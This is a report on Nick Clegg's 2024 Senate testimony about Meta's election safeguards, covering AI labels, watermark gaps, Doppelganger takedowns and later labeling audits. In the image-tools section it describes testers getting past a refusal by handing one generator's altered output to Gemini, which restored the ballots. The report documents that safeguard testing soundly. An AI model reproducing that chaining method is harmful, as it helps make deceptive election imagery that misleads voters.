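# Nick Clegg's September 2024 Senate Testimony on AI and Election Threats

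## The hearing and what Clegg told it

On 18 September 2024 Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, testified before the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence about how Meta was protecting that year's elections. The committee, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, wanted to know what Meta was doing about foreign governments that used its services, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, to mislead voters, and about new AI tools that could make such deception cheaper and more convincing. Clegg described labels on AI-generated content, the removal of covert influence networks, and rules on misinformation and political advertising, supported by outside fact-checkers.

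The Senate Intelligence Committee's official record, *Open Hearing* (2025), is subtitled "Foreign Threats to Elections in 2024: Roles and Responsibilities of U.S. Technology Providers". The hearing took place 48 days before the presidential election. Clegg testified alongside Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, and Brad Smith, president of Microsoft. Two days before the hearing, in *Senate Intel Hearing*, Keesing, Neikrie and colleagues (2024) still expected a fourth witness from the software company Adobe. X, formerly Twitter, sent nobody. The office of Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the committee, said X had "declined to send an appropriate witness". X replied that its invited witness, Nick Pickles, had resigned on 6 September, NBC Philadelphia reported.

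Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who led the Liberal Democrats from 2007 to 2015, joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2018 and became its president of global affairs in 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nick Clegg steps down as Meta's global policy chief* (2025). In January 2025 Meta named his deputy Joel Kaplan, an executive with "staunch Republican ties", to succeed him, as reported in Bloomberg's *Meta's Clegg to Exit; Kaplan Promoted to Global Affairs Chief* (2025). Clegg left that March, about six months after the hearing, so anyone who wants Meta to stand by his testimony now has to take it up with the company. He has since said that Silicon Valley companies, including Meta, took up Donald Trump's politics out of self-interest, according to The News International's *Silicon Valley's political turn* (2026). Kaplan is also due to leave in 2027, as Meta confirmed to Law360 in *Meta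 Policy Chief To Leave After 15 Years*.

In 2017 Facebook gave the committee the first evidence of what turned out to be a large Russian operation around the 2016 election. Warner recalled in his opening statement that Russia had used tens of thousands of fake accounts, on large and small platforms, to pose as American political, religious and social groups. The committee then recommended that government and industry share more threat information, that platforms be more open, and that outside researchers get more help. Warner wanted the 2024 hearing to serve as a "status check" on those recommendations, and he called the companies' progress since 2016 "uneven".

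He also gave reasons for thinking the danger had grown. Foreign governments had learned that influence campaigns were cheap and effective, and AI had made the campaigns larger and more sophisticated. Many Americans had lost trust in their institutions, so foreign services could amplify what Americans were already saying instead of inventing stories. Lawsuits had discouraged officials and companies from sharing warnings, and academic groups that used to track disinformation, such as the Stanford Internet Observatory, had closed their election work. The Justice Department had also just exposed Russian payments to American online influencers and the Doppelganger campaign, which published counterfeit pages of real news outlets.

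### Two pledges without enforcement

Clegg told the senators that Meta was proud to have signed two sets of voluntary promises. The older dates from July 2023, when seven companies agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Most concern the safety of AI models in general, such as testing them before release and guarding them against theft. In the fifth, which bears on elections, signatories agreed to develop ways for people to tell when audio or visual content is AI-generated, through provenance metadata (information stored with a file about how it was made), watermarking, or both. They also agreed to build tools to check whether a file came from their own system.

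The commitments on particular models covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as the benchmark for images. The White House described the pledges as a first step toward binding obligations, and the companies meant to keep them until regulation was in place. Some commitments called for outside oversight, but AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that nobody had settled who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

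The second pledge, AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), was announced at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. Twenty companies, including X, signed at the launch, according to PBS News' *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The total later reached 27. The accord covered convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake the words or actions of candidates and election officials, or that misinform people about when, where and how to vote. The signatories set themselves seven goals, from preventing such content to educating the public about it, and committed to eight steps "through 2024".

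Those steps are loosely worded. Companies would be "working toward" attaching machine-readable information to AI content, "seeking to detect" deceptive material on their platforms and "seeking to appropriately address" what they found. Addressing it "may include" publishing a policy or adding context, so a company could honor the accord and still leave a fake video online. The accord has no auditor, reporting deadline or penalty. Its definition also leaves out text, so the pledge largely didn't cover the counterfeit Fox News and Washington Post pages that Warner displayed, which relied on false headlines and articles under real reporters' names.

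The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, had praised the signatories but asked how anyone could tell whether their promises were more than "PR window-dressing". To find out, Warner wrote to the signatories on 14 May 2024 with nine questions and gave them ten days to answer (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Sen Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through on Commitments*, 2024). He asked, among other things, how they attached and read provenance signals, how victims of impersonation could report it, and whether they would join a shared database of harmful content.

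Twenty companies replied, including Meta and X, and four did not. When Warner published the replies in August, he found "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how the companies enforced their own policies, and he was even more worried about the lack of reliable ways to share information, according to Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024). He put the complaint more briefly at the September hearing, asking, "Where is the beef?"

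### The documents, and what changed after June

Clegg's testimony exists in several differing versions. The fullest is the six-page written statement, *Testimony of Nick Clegg* (2024), which covers voting information, banned content, political advertising, influence networks, fact-checking and AI. The statement he read aloud is a few hundred words long and more confident in tone. In it he said Meta had made "industry leading efforts" to label AI content, but he left out the written statement's warning that people who want to deceive would look for ways around the safeguards. He also left out that adversaries were already using AI to produce profile photos and fake articles, and that Meta would have acted differently on certain issues in 2020.

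His answers to senators at the hearing are a third source, and the most revealing, because some of his concessions appear nowhere else. The official record also includes written answers to "questions for the record", which senators send after a hearing. The table of contents credits Meta's answers to Meta Platforms rather than to Clegg, whereas named executives answered for Microsoft and Google.

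Much of the written statement had already appeared in Meta (2024), an 11 June letter in which Kevin Martin, the company's vice president for North America policy, answered Warner's May questions. The September statement repeats whole passages with little or no change: the boast that no other technology company does more to protect elections, the headline figures on staff and spending, the description of the fact-checking network, the rules on AI in political advertisements, and the claim that Meta's labeling was at the "cutting edge" of what was technically possible.

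The September additions deal mostly with foreign interference, the subject of the hearing. Clegg said how many influence networks Meta had removed and how many technical traces of Doppelganger it had published. He described an Iranian attempt to reach political figures through WhatsApp, and a Russian campaign that filled fictitious news sites with what were probably AI-written summaries of real articles. He mentioned Meta's ban on new political ads in the last week before a US election. He also warned against "seeing foreign interference where it is not", answering Republican complaints about 2020 before anyone on the committee could raise them.

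Clegg's written statement omitted four points that Martin had made to Warner in June. Martin had said that it was "not yet possible to identify all AI-generated content" and that people could strip out the invisible markers. He had also said that makers of audio and video generators lagged behind makers of image generators in adding such signals. To cover the gap, he wrote, Meta would require users to disclose realistic AI-generated video and audio, and might penalize those who failed to. Finally, he had noted that the White House pledge on watermarking applied to frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. Clegg wrote only that Meta adds a label when users disclose, and he mentioned penalties only for advertisers.

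A senator who prepared from the September statement alone would have come away with a more optimistic view of labeling than Meta's own account in June supported. This was hardly concealment, since Warner had published the June letter himself. Martin was also answering detailed questions about detection, while Clegg was introducing Meta's work to a whole committee.

### What Clegg undertook

Most of the testimony describes what Meta said it was already doing. The table separates those descriptions from statements about what Meta would do next.

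| Subject | Existing practice, by Clegg's account | Promise about the future | Where he said it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI content that users post | Meta labels it on detecting standard signals or when the uploader discloses it, and may add a more prominent label if the risk of deception is high | Improve detection; label a fake attack on a candidate even without proof of foreign origin, with demotion (showing it to fewer people) as an option | Written statement; answer to Jon Ossoff |
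| Images from Meta's own AI tool | Meta adds visible markers, invisible watermarks and metadata | Continue working with the industry | Written statement |
| Influence networks | Meta removes them and publishes reports and technical traces | Keep making deception harder and more costly | Written statement |
| Voting information | Meta bans false claims about how, when and where to vote, and links to official sources | Keep the rules under review | Written statement |
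| Fact-checking | Meta demotes stories that outside fact-checkers rate false | Give Marco Rubio the list of fact-checkers | Written statement; answer to Rubio |
| Political advertising | Advertisers must name who pays and disclose realistic AI content; Meta takes no new political ads in the final week | Reject ads that lack the AI disclosure | Written statement |
| Government pressure | Meta no longer demotes a story to give fact-checkers time to examine it | Strive to act independently of governments | Answers to Rubio and Tom Cotton |

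Clegg promised little. He set no target for how quickly Meta would find a network or how much AI content it would catch, and he did not commit to keeping any of the existing practices after the election. Only a few items were specific enough for the committee to check before the vote, chiefly the advertising ban in the final week and the list for Rubio. His answer to Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, was firm ("We would label it"), but it depended on a case arising and on Meta recognizing the fake.

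Warner asked how many Americans had seen the counterfeit news pages and how many Russian advertisements had got past the companies' checks, and he hoped for preliminary figures by the middle of the following week. He also asked what extra staff and resources each company would have ready for the days after the vote. Smith had called the last 48 hours before the election the most dangerous time, and Warner thought the 48 hours after the polls closed could be just as bad. Walker said he would be happy to provide the advertising data, but Clegg made no such promise at the hearing.

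### Warner's worry and Rubio's

Warner made these requests because he believed the platforms were doing too little. He said that most outside observers thought the companies had cut back on enforcing their own rules, and that the Treasury Department had found Russian actors, some of them under sanctions, still using Meta's and Google's advertising tools. He doubted that even a technically adept reader would notice the odd web address on a counterfeit page. In letters to technology companies before the 2026 midterm elections, Warner (2026) still counted voluntary pledges among "some of the only meaningful interventions" available, but said they were no substitute for federal law. In August 2026, House members told Meta that its approach to that year's elections was "inadequate", in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026).

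Marco Rubio of Florida, the committee's senior Republican, feared the opposite error. He had no objection to removing counterfeit news pages or stories that a foreign government had made up, but he saw a problem when foreign accounts amplified views that Americans already held. If an American opposes aid to Ukraine and Russian accounts spread that person's posts, Rubio argued, removing the Russian accounts taints the American, who is then accused of doing Moscow's work for holding a legitimate opinion. He pointed to 2020, when 51 former intelligence officials said a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop looked like Russian disinformation, and platforms restricted the story, which proved not to be Russian disinformation. Rubio also read aloud the fact-checking passage from Clegg's written statement and asked how the same system would treat the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory,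 which was once considered false but had come to be taken seriously.

Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, went further. Citing the committee's own report, he said that Twitter users in 2016 had produced more election content in about three hours than all the Russian agents together, and he considered the suppression of the laptop story far worse interference than foreign memes. Angus King, an independent from Maine, proposed a clear rule of acting against foreign operations and leaving Americans alone. Most of those present could agree to that, but it does not settle Rubio's case, where the speaker is American and only the amplifier is foreign. Warner thought the platforms should stop foreign intelligence services from picking out and boosting divisive American posts.

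Clegg's best answer to both men was that Meta looks for behavior, mainly networks of fake accounts, rather than opinions. If that works as described, Meta can remove the Russian accounts and leave the American's post up. But this approach does not address the stigma that troubled Rubio, and it does not work for labels and fact-checks, which require someone to judge the content itself. When Clegg tried to distinguish playful uses of AI from dangerous ones, Cotton asked who would draw that line, but his time had run out and Clegg did not answer.

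## Labels on AI-generated content

Meta can label AI content only if it knows that AI made it. In 2024, it relied mainly on signals that AI tools left in the files they made and on disclosures by the people who posted them. The system Clegg described therefore depended heavily on the cooperation of toolmakers and users.

### How the labels work

Meta controls every step only for images made with its own AI tool. Clegg wrote that when the tool makes a photorealistic image, Meta puts a visible marker on it, applies the label "Imagined with AI", and embeds an invisible watermark and provenance metadata in the file. Other companies' software can easily read the metadata, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it because it is stored alongside the picture rather than in it. The invisible watermark is part of the picture, so it is harder to lose, but only software designed to detect it can find it.

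Meta labels content from elsewhere "AI info" if it detects an industry-standard signal or if the uploader discloses the use of AI. The two main standards come from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. C2PA promotes Content Credentials, a tamper-evident record of how a file was made, and IPTC maintains a photo metadata standard with a field for AI-generated material. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) quotes an announcement in which Meta said it would read both. This would let Meta label images made with tools from six other companies, including Google and OpenAI, but only once those companies began adding the metadata.

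Meta told Warner in June 2024 that it removes AI content only when the content breaks another rule, such as the ban on voter interference. An "AI info" label doesn't affect whether a post stays up. If altered content creates "a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" on an important matter, Meta may add a more prominent label. Clegg didn't explain who judges that risk or how quickly.

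Meta has a stricter rule for political advertisers, who must disclose realistic images, video or audio that show a real person saying or doing something they didn't, a realistic person who doesn't exist, or an invented or altered event. Meta rejects an ad if it finds that the advertiser failed to disclose such content, and it can penalize repeated failures. It also barred political advertisers from making ads with its own generative AI tools, according to OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024).

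The labels on ordinary posts cover images, audio and video, but not text, so the probably AI-written articles on the fictitious Russian news sites that Clegg mentioned would have carried no label. The gap is smaller for still images. Meta requires disclosure only for realistic video and audio, so someone who posts an AI picture from a tool that leaves no signal doesn't have to disclose it, and Meta has nothing to detect. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, found the same limit on Instagram in August 2026. TikTok and YouTube had broader disclosure rules.

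### Fakes without a signal

Meta had already admitted in June that people could strip out hidden markers and that audio and video tools lagged behind image tools in adding them. At the hearing, Clegg praised the industry's progress on shared watermarks but conceded a more basic problem, that "bad actors" such as Russian networks would not add them. "They are not going to put the watermark on," Warner said, and Clegg replied, "Correct." By this account, the labels mostly identify content from people who aren't trying to hide that it was made with AI. Clegg's answer to the rest was to remove the networks of fake accounts behind it.

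Meta also lets people download the weights of its Llama language models, the numbers that make a model work, and run copies on their own machines without Meta's supervision. Warner had asked whether Meta's license terms required companies building on its models to attach provenance signals. Kevin Martin, who answered for Meta, wrote that the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses prohibited intentional deception and allowed Meta to audit users, and that Meta could act against licensees who broke the terms. He mentioned no requirement to attach signals. Such a license may restrain an identifiable company, but it would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

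Martin also described Stable Signature, a research project at Meta's FAIR laboratory that builds an invisible watermark into how some image generators produce pictures. Users of an ordinary open-source generator can switch off the step that adds the watermark, and Meta hoped to make that impossible. Even if it succeeded, the technique would not apply to Llama 2 and Llama 3, which write text.

### Ossoff, Collins and Cotton

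Jon Ossoff asked what the companies would do if a fake attacking a candidate appeared shortly before the vote, and they could show it was fake but not that a foreign actor had made it. Clegg said Meta would label it to show users that its truth was "under real question", and could also demote it. Walker added that Google would alert the government's foreign influence task force.

Clegg's answer was firmer than his written statement, where he wrote only that Meta "may" add a prominent label. It also implied a different kind of label. The "AI info" label shows users how a file was made, whereas the one Clegg offered Ossoff casts doubt on what the file shows, so someone has to decide that it is false. Smith thought companies should have confidence "approaching certainty" before acting. He had earlier described a fake audio recording that he said a Russian group released two days before Slovakia's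 2023 election. In a case like that, a company that waits until it is nearly certain may have only hours left when a label could help.

A later case resembled Ossoff's scenario. During the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran, an account posing as a news outlet posted an AI-generated video of damaged buildings in Haifa. Someone in the Philippines ran the account, and the video drew more than 700,000 views, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content*. After receiving a report about the video, Meta declined to remove it or add a "high risk" label.

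In 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, overturned Meta's refusal to label the video. *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* told Meta to write separate rules for AI content and to use the detection tools that it and other companies already had. Meta's refusal didn't break Clegg's promise, because the video concerned a war rather than a candidate. But Meta was aware of the fake video and still didn't apply its strongest label.

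Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, asked Smith why platforms couldn't label posts by where they came from, perhaps with an "R" for Russia, instead of by whether AI had made them, and let readers judge for themselves. Such labels would cover text and human-made propaganda, and platforms wouldn't have to rule on truth. Smith called the idea interesting but preferred to start by marking authentic material. He said Microsoft had worked with the Republican National Convention to attach credentials to more than 4,000 images, and he wanted to deal with content from which someone had removed them.

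Collins's proposal is difficult to carry out because it requires knowing where content comes from. Smith told King that companies can often, but not always, tell when content is foreign, and King pointed out that an operator in Moscow or Tehran may connect through a server elsewhere. Meta already labels media outlets that it considers state-controlled. Covert accounts, however, pose as Americans, and Meta removes them once it has traced their network, which leaves no posts to label with an "R".

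Tom Cotton worried about how governments would use the power to police fakes. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had just signed three laws that Cotton said would criminalize deepfakes before an election. Cotton asked how Google and Meta planned to comply, and whether they would have people arrested for AI memes of Donald Trump rescuing ducks and geese. Walker and Clegg said they needed time to study the laws. Warner then asked the companies to analyze similar laws in Alabama, Texas and Florida. Texas and Florida are large Republican-led states, which made it harder to dismiss such laws as peculiar to California.

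Meta's ordinary label partly avoids Cotton's objection, because nobody at Meta would have to decide what is satire. A duck meme and a forged speech would both get the label if their files carried a signal that they were AI-generated. The prominent label and demotion do not avoid the objection, because both require someone to judge what is deceptive and important.

### How much AI content gets a label

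From 1 to 29 October 2024, just before the election, users saw "AI info" labels on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*. They interacted with the label on nearly 6 million pieces across all of Meta's apps, less than 2 percent of the Facebook figure. These counts don't measure how much AI content Meta missed. Outside tests are more useful for that.

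AI Forensics, a research organization, examined top search results on TikTok and Instagram in 2025. It found only 13 posts with AI imagery on Instagram, of which 23 percent had a label. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, left less room for error by posting its own AI images and videos, so it knew they were AI-generated. In its first audit, in October 2025, five platforms labeled 169 of 516 posts. Meta regularly failed to label the output of its own tools and didn't dispute the findings. In a repeat audit in March 2026, Instagram came last and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

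| Audit | What it examined | Labeled across platforms | Labeled on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, 2025 | AI posts in top search results on two platforms | About half on TikTok | 23% of 13 posts |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 test posts on five platforms | 169 (33%) | No separate figure |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI files, posted on five platforms | At best 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) | 15 of 105 (14%) |
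| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 test uploads on four platforms | 36 (61%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |

Instagram did poorly in March apparently because it read only ordinary photo metadata, IPTC concluded. Meta's tool recorded the use of AI in that metadata, while Google's and OpenAI's tools recorded it in Content Credentials. LinkedIn read only Content Credentials and so missed images from Meta. Clegg had told the senators in 2024 that companies had made "real material progress" on interoperable standards, but eighteen months later the platforms were still failing to read one another's marks. Yet Meta's plan for the 2026 elections, published that February, included C2PA among the signals it used for labeling, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

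By September Instagram was labeling test files from both Google and OpenAI, so Meta had probably closed that gap. The improvement from 14 to 82 percent still calls for some caution, because Rijsbosch and colleagues tested files from ten tools, while Indicator had used only Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rijsbosch and colleagues also tested only 17 files on Instagram, all generated from a simple prompt for a person walking down a street. Instagram missed both files from Kling AI and a video from Luma, whose output carried a visible watermark but no hidden signal.

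In their other experiment, which is more relevant to elections, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, using search terms such as "war" and "trump" along with some about AI, and checked 500 by hand. The platforms themselves had labeled only 33 percent of the posts the researchers judged to be deepfakes, and the median deepfake had 160,000 views. The 33 percent figure covers all four platforms, so Instagram's own rate may differ. A plausible reason for the gap between the two experiments is that the test files came straight from the generator with most of their signals intact, while deepfakes in circulation have often been passed between people.

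Platforms themselves cause some of the loss of provenance signals. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts again, most of the original signals were gone, although Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect their own. Instagram did not record its labels in the video files, so a person who saves a labeled video and posts it elsewhere may pass it on without the label. Clegg had written that labels would help people "if they see the same content elsewhere", but they would help only people who had already seen the labeled copy and remembered it.

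Users can also miss a label that is present. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that Meta's labels often appeared only after a user expanded the post's description. In August 2026, Instagram showed some labels directly but still kept others in the description, one or two clicks away.

### What the image tools will make

Clegg testified about marking the images that Meta's tool produces, but left open which images it should refuse to make. In the spring of 2026, the Brennan Center asked six image generators for deceptive election pictures, and all six produced some. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, reran the tests that October and found real safety improvements at only one company.

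That company was OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Ahmed (2026) reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that Meta AI had got worse on one prompt. It produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. An image generator can answer the same request differently on different days, so one changed answer is weak evidence that Meta had relaxed its rules, but it does show that the April refusal was not a dependable safeguard.

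Refusals can also be undone with a second tool. When testers asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, a tool from Runway, a video and image company, made the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The testers gave the result to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back.

Meta also appears to label its own images less fully than Clegg described. Rijsbosch and colleagues checked an image from Meta AI in September 2026 and recorded metadata but no visible watermark, although they noted visible watermarks on files from several other tools. None of their four detection methods was designed to find Meta's invisible watermark, so it may well have been present.

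### After the Tech Accord

The Tech Accord's commitments ran only through 2024. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what signatories had reported in their replies to Warner, in updates for the accord's website, and in answers to the center's own questions in December 2024. On average, the companies' reports covered about two thirds of the eight commitments. Six companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, responded all three times. Meta was not among them, although Clegg was proud that it had signed the accord.

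Even a good score in that review is weak evidence of what a firm did. The Brennan Center's *Appendix* (2025) explains that the reviewers accepted every statement as true and rated how complete and specific it was. A firm that did the work but reported it badly could therefore score below one that did less and described it well.

Warner tried again before the midterms, writing to 17 companies, including Meta, on 16 March 2026, according to his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). He asked for public commitments but could not compel them. Several requests addressed weaknesses that Meta had admitted in 2024. He wanted platforms to develop ways of detecting fakes that carry no credentials or watermarks, and AI companies to write provenance requirements into their licenses, which Martin had not addressed in his answer about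 Llama.

By then American campaigns were using the technology openly. Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms* reported that at least 15 campaign ads with AI-generated content had aired since November, and that the Senate Republicans' official account had posted a deepfake of the Texas Democrat James Talarico. On Facebook or Instagram, an unpaid post like that would fall under the disclosure rule for ordinary uploaders, and Meta's threat to reject undisclosed ads would not apply.

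Some of the companies' voluntary promises have since become law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks in their output, with four extra months for systems already on the market. California's AI Transparency Act, which is separate from the deepfake laws that Cotton criticized, requires companies to provide provenance data for the images they generate and to offer the public free detection tools. These duties fall first on the companies that make the images, and the marks help only if someone checks for them. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots weren't checking for the marks after the California law took effect.

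## Finding and removing foreign influence networks

Clegg told Warner that removing networks of fake accounts was "the only foolproof way" to deal with fakes without a watermark, because otherwise Meta would be "playing Whac-A-Mole" with individual posts.

Meta bans what it calls coordinated inauthentic behavior, in which several accounts, fake or real, work together to mislead people about who they are or what they are doing. The rule covers deception about the accounts, whether or not their posts are true, so an American who repeats Russian propaganda under his own name does not break it.

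### How Meta takes down a network

Clegg gave an example of the search for deceptive behavior when Susan Collins asked about Chinese interest in state and local races. He said Meta had recently disabled dozens of Facebook and Instagram accounts in a Chinese network aimed at Sikhs in the United States. He said the team had analyzed how the accounts behaved because their posts could look like ordinary people's posts.

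Once investigators confirm a network, Meta removes it, studies its tactics and builds tools to make those tactics harder to reuse. It describes cases in its Adversarial Threat Report, which Clegg said came out every 12 weeks. It also posts threat indicators, such as web domains, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so other companies can block the same domains. Some cases start with user reports. Clegg wrote that Meta investigated the Iranian operation on WhatsApp after people reported the messages, then blocked the activity and warned law enforcement and the presidential campaigns.

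Clegg told the committee that Meta had removed more than 200 networks since 2017, published more than 6,000 indicators of Doppelganger's activity, and blocked about 5,000 Doppelganger accounts and pages in three months of 2024. After the election, Clegg (2024) wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that Meta had removed around 20 new networks that year. Since 2017 it had traced 39 networks to Russia, 31 to Iran and 11 to China, so the three countries that dominated the hearing accounted for fewer than half of the total.

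These figures include only what Meta caught. Jon Ossoff asked Google's Kent Walker whether his company was mostly on top of foreign operations or lacked the ability "to know how much you don't know". Walker chose the second, and said he thought a social network like Meta had more behavioral evidence to work with than Google did. But Meta can't count the networks it misses either. The figure of 5,000 accounts and pages is also ambiguous, because it shows both that Meta was blocking Doppelganger in bulk and that the campaign's operators still thought Facebook was worth targeting two years after Meta identified it.

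This focus on behavior gives Marco Rubio part of what he wanted, because Meta can remove fake Russian accounts without judging the American posts they spread. This approach is harder to apply when real accounts take part, because investigators have to decide who joined the deception and who merely agreed with its message. Ossoff worried that detection tools might suppress genuine American speech that resembled what foreign actors amplify. Walker conceded that the platforms could not avoid some assessment of content.

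Before the election, fabricated videos that US intelligence linked to Russia circulated on X and Telegram, and a few Americans reposted them on Meta's apps. Clegg said Meta labeled the reposts as reportedly linked to Russian influence actors. These labels associated Americans' posts with Russia, which is close to the stigma Rubio had warned about.

### The counterfeit Post and Fox News pages

The pages that Warner and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, displayed at the hearing came from Doppelganger. On 4 September 2024 the Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 web domains used in the campaign, including washingtonpost.pm, which imitated the newspaper's address. It said three Russian companies, Social Design Agency, Structura and ANO Dialog, ran the campaign under the direction of Vladimir Putin's presidential administration. Its *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024)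 relied on money laundering and trademark law, so the government did not have to prove that any article was false.

The copies were careful. *Doppelganger* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group that investigates online influence operations, describes articles that used the name of Loveday Morris, a real Post reporter, and were surrounded by links to genuine Post stories. One, headlined "Goodbye, Ukraine!", argued that the war had exposed problems within NATO. Another accused the Democrats of planning large-scale election fraud and included an AI-generated picture of Joe Biden losing a race to Donald Trump.

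To show such an article to a Facebook user, the operators needed a website, a link to it and an account to post the link. They often bought an ad as well. Meta had a different defense against each of these.

Meta couldn't delete the article because it was on somebody else's website. Meta's AI labels don't cover text, and fact-checkers can do little with an opinion piece like "Goodbye, Ukraine!". Trademark was a better basis for action, since a platform only has to establish that the page is a counterfeit. Warner thought the companies protected other brands well and should have done the same for Fox News and the Post. Walker said Google removed such material when it received complaints, but people may already have read it by then.

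Meta can block links to a domain once it knows about it, but Clegg acknowledged in December that the operators had quickly replaced many of the domains Meta exposed. The operators also hid their pages from investigators. SecurityWeek reported that investigators who went directly to the domains found a blank page or an error message, while people who followed the campaign's posts and ads reached the propaganda.

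Meta's behavioral method should have worked best against fake accounts. Doppelganger used profiles posing as Americans to leave comments with links, and investigators could look for signs that the same people ran the profiles. However, the operators could make new accounts in bulk. The Social Science Research Council describes large networks of automatically created Facebook accounts, active since 2022, that served both Doppelganger and ordinary scams. These networks kept running ads for years despite repeated violations.

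Meta reviews ads before showing them, so an ad should have faced an extra check. In the United States, political advertisers must also submit official identification and a US mailing address, as the Tech Transparency Project explains. The identity check is useful only if the advertiser admits that the ad is political, which a propagandist has every reason not to do, or if Meta recognizes that it is.

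Meta had already exposed counterfeit Post and Fox News articles in a threat report that named Structura and Social Design Agency as the companies behind them, according to The Record's *Russians impersonate Washington Post and Fox News with anti-Ukraine stories*. When Warner asked how the pages had got through, Clegg instead pointed to Rossiya Segodnya, a Russian state media organization that he said had "spawned a lot of this activity". He said Meta had banned it within the previous 48 hours, and he called the pages on Warner's panel a manifestation of its work.

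That answer doesn't fit the Justice Department's account, which blamed three other companies for the counterfeit pages. The ban did address a real problem, since it also covered the state broadcaster RT, which Warner said had covertly paid American influencers. He thanked Meta for acting. The full ban went well beyond Meta's earlier measures, which blocked Russian state media from advertising and ranked their posts lower in users' feeds. But it targeted organizations with publicly known names, and Doppelganger's fake profiles did not use those names.

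### Advertising after the sanctions

Warner's sharpest charge was that sanctioned Russian actors could still buy ads from Google and Meta. Walker, answering for Google, said it had taken down about 11,000 efforts by Russian-linked entities to post content on YouTube and similar services. Clegg did not respond to the charge. When Warner later asked why nobody had caught the counterfeit pages, Clegg again spoke of the need to remove the networks behind them.

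Four months later, independent researchers published strong evidence for Warner's charge, although it came from Europe. In *Influence by Design*, Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025) examined files leaked from Social Design Agency, a company the European Union had sanctioned in July 2023 and the United States in March 2024. They compared 452 of its cartoons with Doppelganger ads collected from Facebook, using software that recognizes an image despite small changes such as an added border. They found 76 of the cartoons in 360 ads.

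The dates on the files are strong evidence of the link. On 3 April 2024, two weeks after the American sanctions, Facebook showed French users two ads with cartoons that the company's artists had made the day before. Each reached about 10,000 people. In January, five ads based on one of the company's written briefs had reached more than 180,000 French users without the required identity check or political disclaimer.

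The leak also contained 480 screenshots from the company's Facebook advertising accounts, which showed what it paid in 2022. Bouchaud and colleagues applied those prices to the ads they found later.

| Period | Estimated payments to Meta | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June–September 2022 | $105,000 | Meta's own report |
| January–July 2023 | $20,000 | Ads in Reset Tech's database, at the midpoint of Meta's price ranges |
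| 17 August–September 2023 | $35,000 | Ads in AI Forensics' database, at 2022 prices |
| October–December 2023 | $78,000 | Same |
| January–March 2024 | $87,000 | Same |
| April–July 2024 | $130,000 | Same |

By this estimate, Meta received about $331,000 after the European sanctions, including $138,000 after the American ones. Prices may have changed since 2022. The researchers covered only France, Germany, Italy and Poland, and did not claim to have found every ad. The sums are tiny for Meta, but at the researchers' average price of $3.22 per thousand people reached, $138,000 would buy an audience of about 43 million, counting the same person again for each ad. The ads in the 2022 screenshots averaged fewer than six clicks per thousand people reached.

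None of this shows that Meta knowingly took money from a sanctioned company. The operators used false names, and the leaked files don't show how the payments got through. In notes from a June 2024 meeting, the sanctioned company's staff complained that political advertising in Germany had become impossible, though they still saw "loopholes" in France, Italy and Poland. They discussed using pictures without links and mixing in harmless content such as cats. Meta's defenses were evidently making the operators' work harder, as Clegg had told the senators, but more in some countries than in others.

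Other advertisers exploited the same weaknesses in North America. ProPublica identified eight deceptive networks that had placed more than 160,000 ads about elections and social issues on over 340 Facebook pages. Some people who clicked were charged unwanted monthly fees or lost their health coverage. Meta removed some ads but left others with identical content, and failed to stop the networks from opening new pages. During Canada's 2025 election, a network of pages advertising deepfaked political content grew from just over 40 pages to 83 in a week, according to *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites* by Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues. A foreign government could use the same methods, though neither case was a proven foreign government campaign.

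### What Clegg claimed about AI

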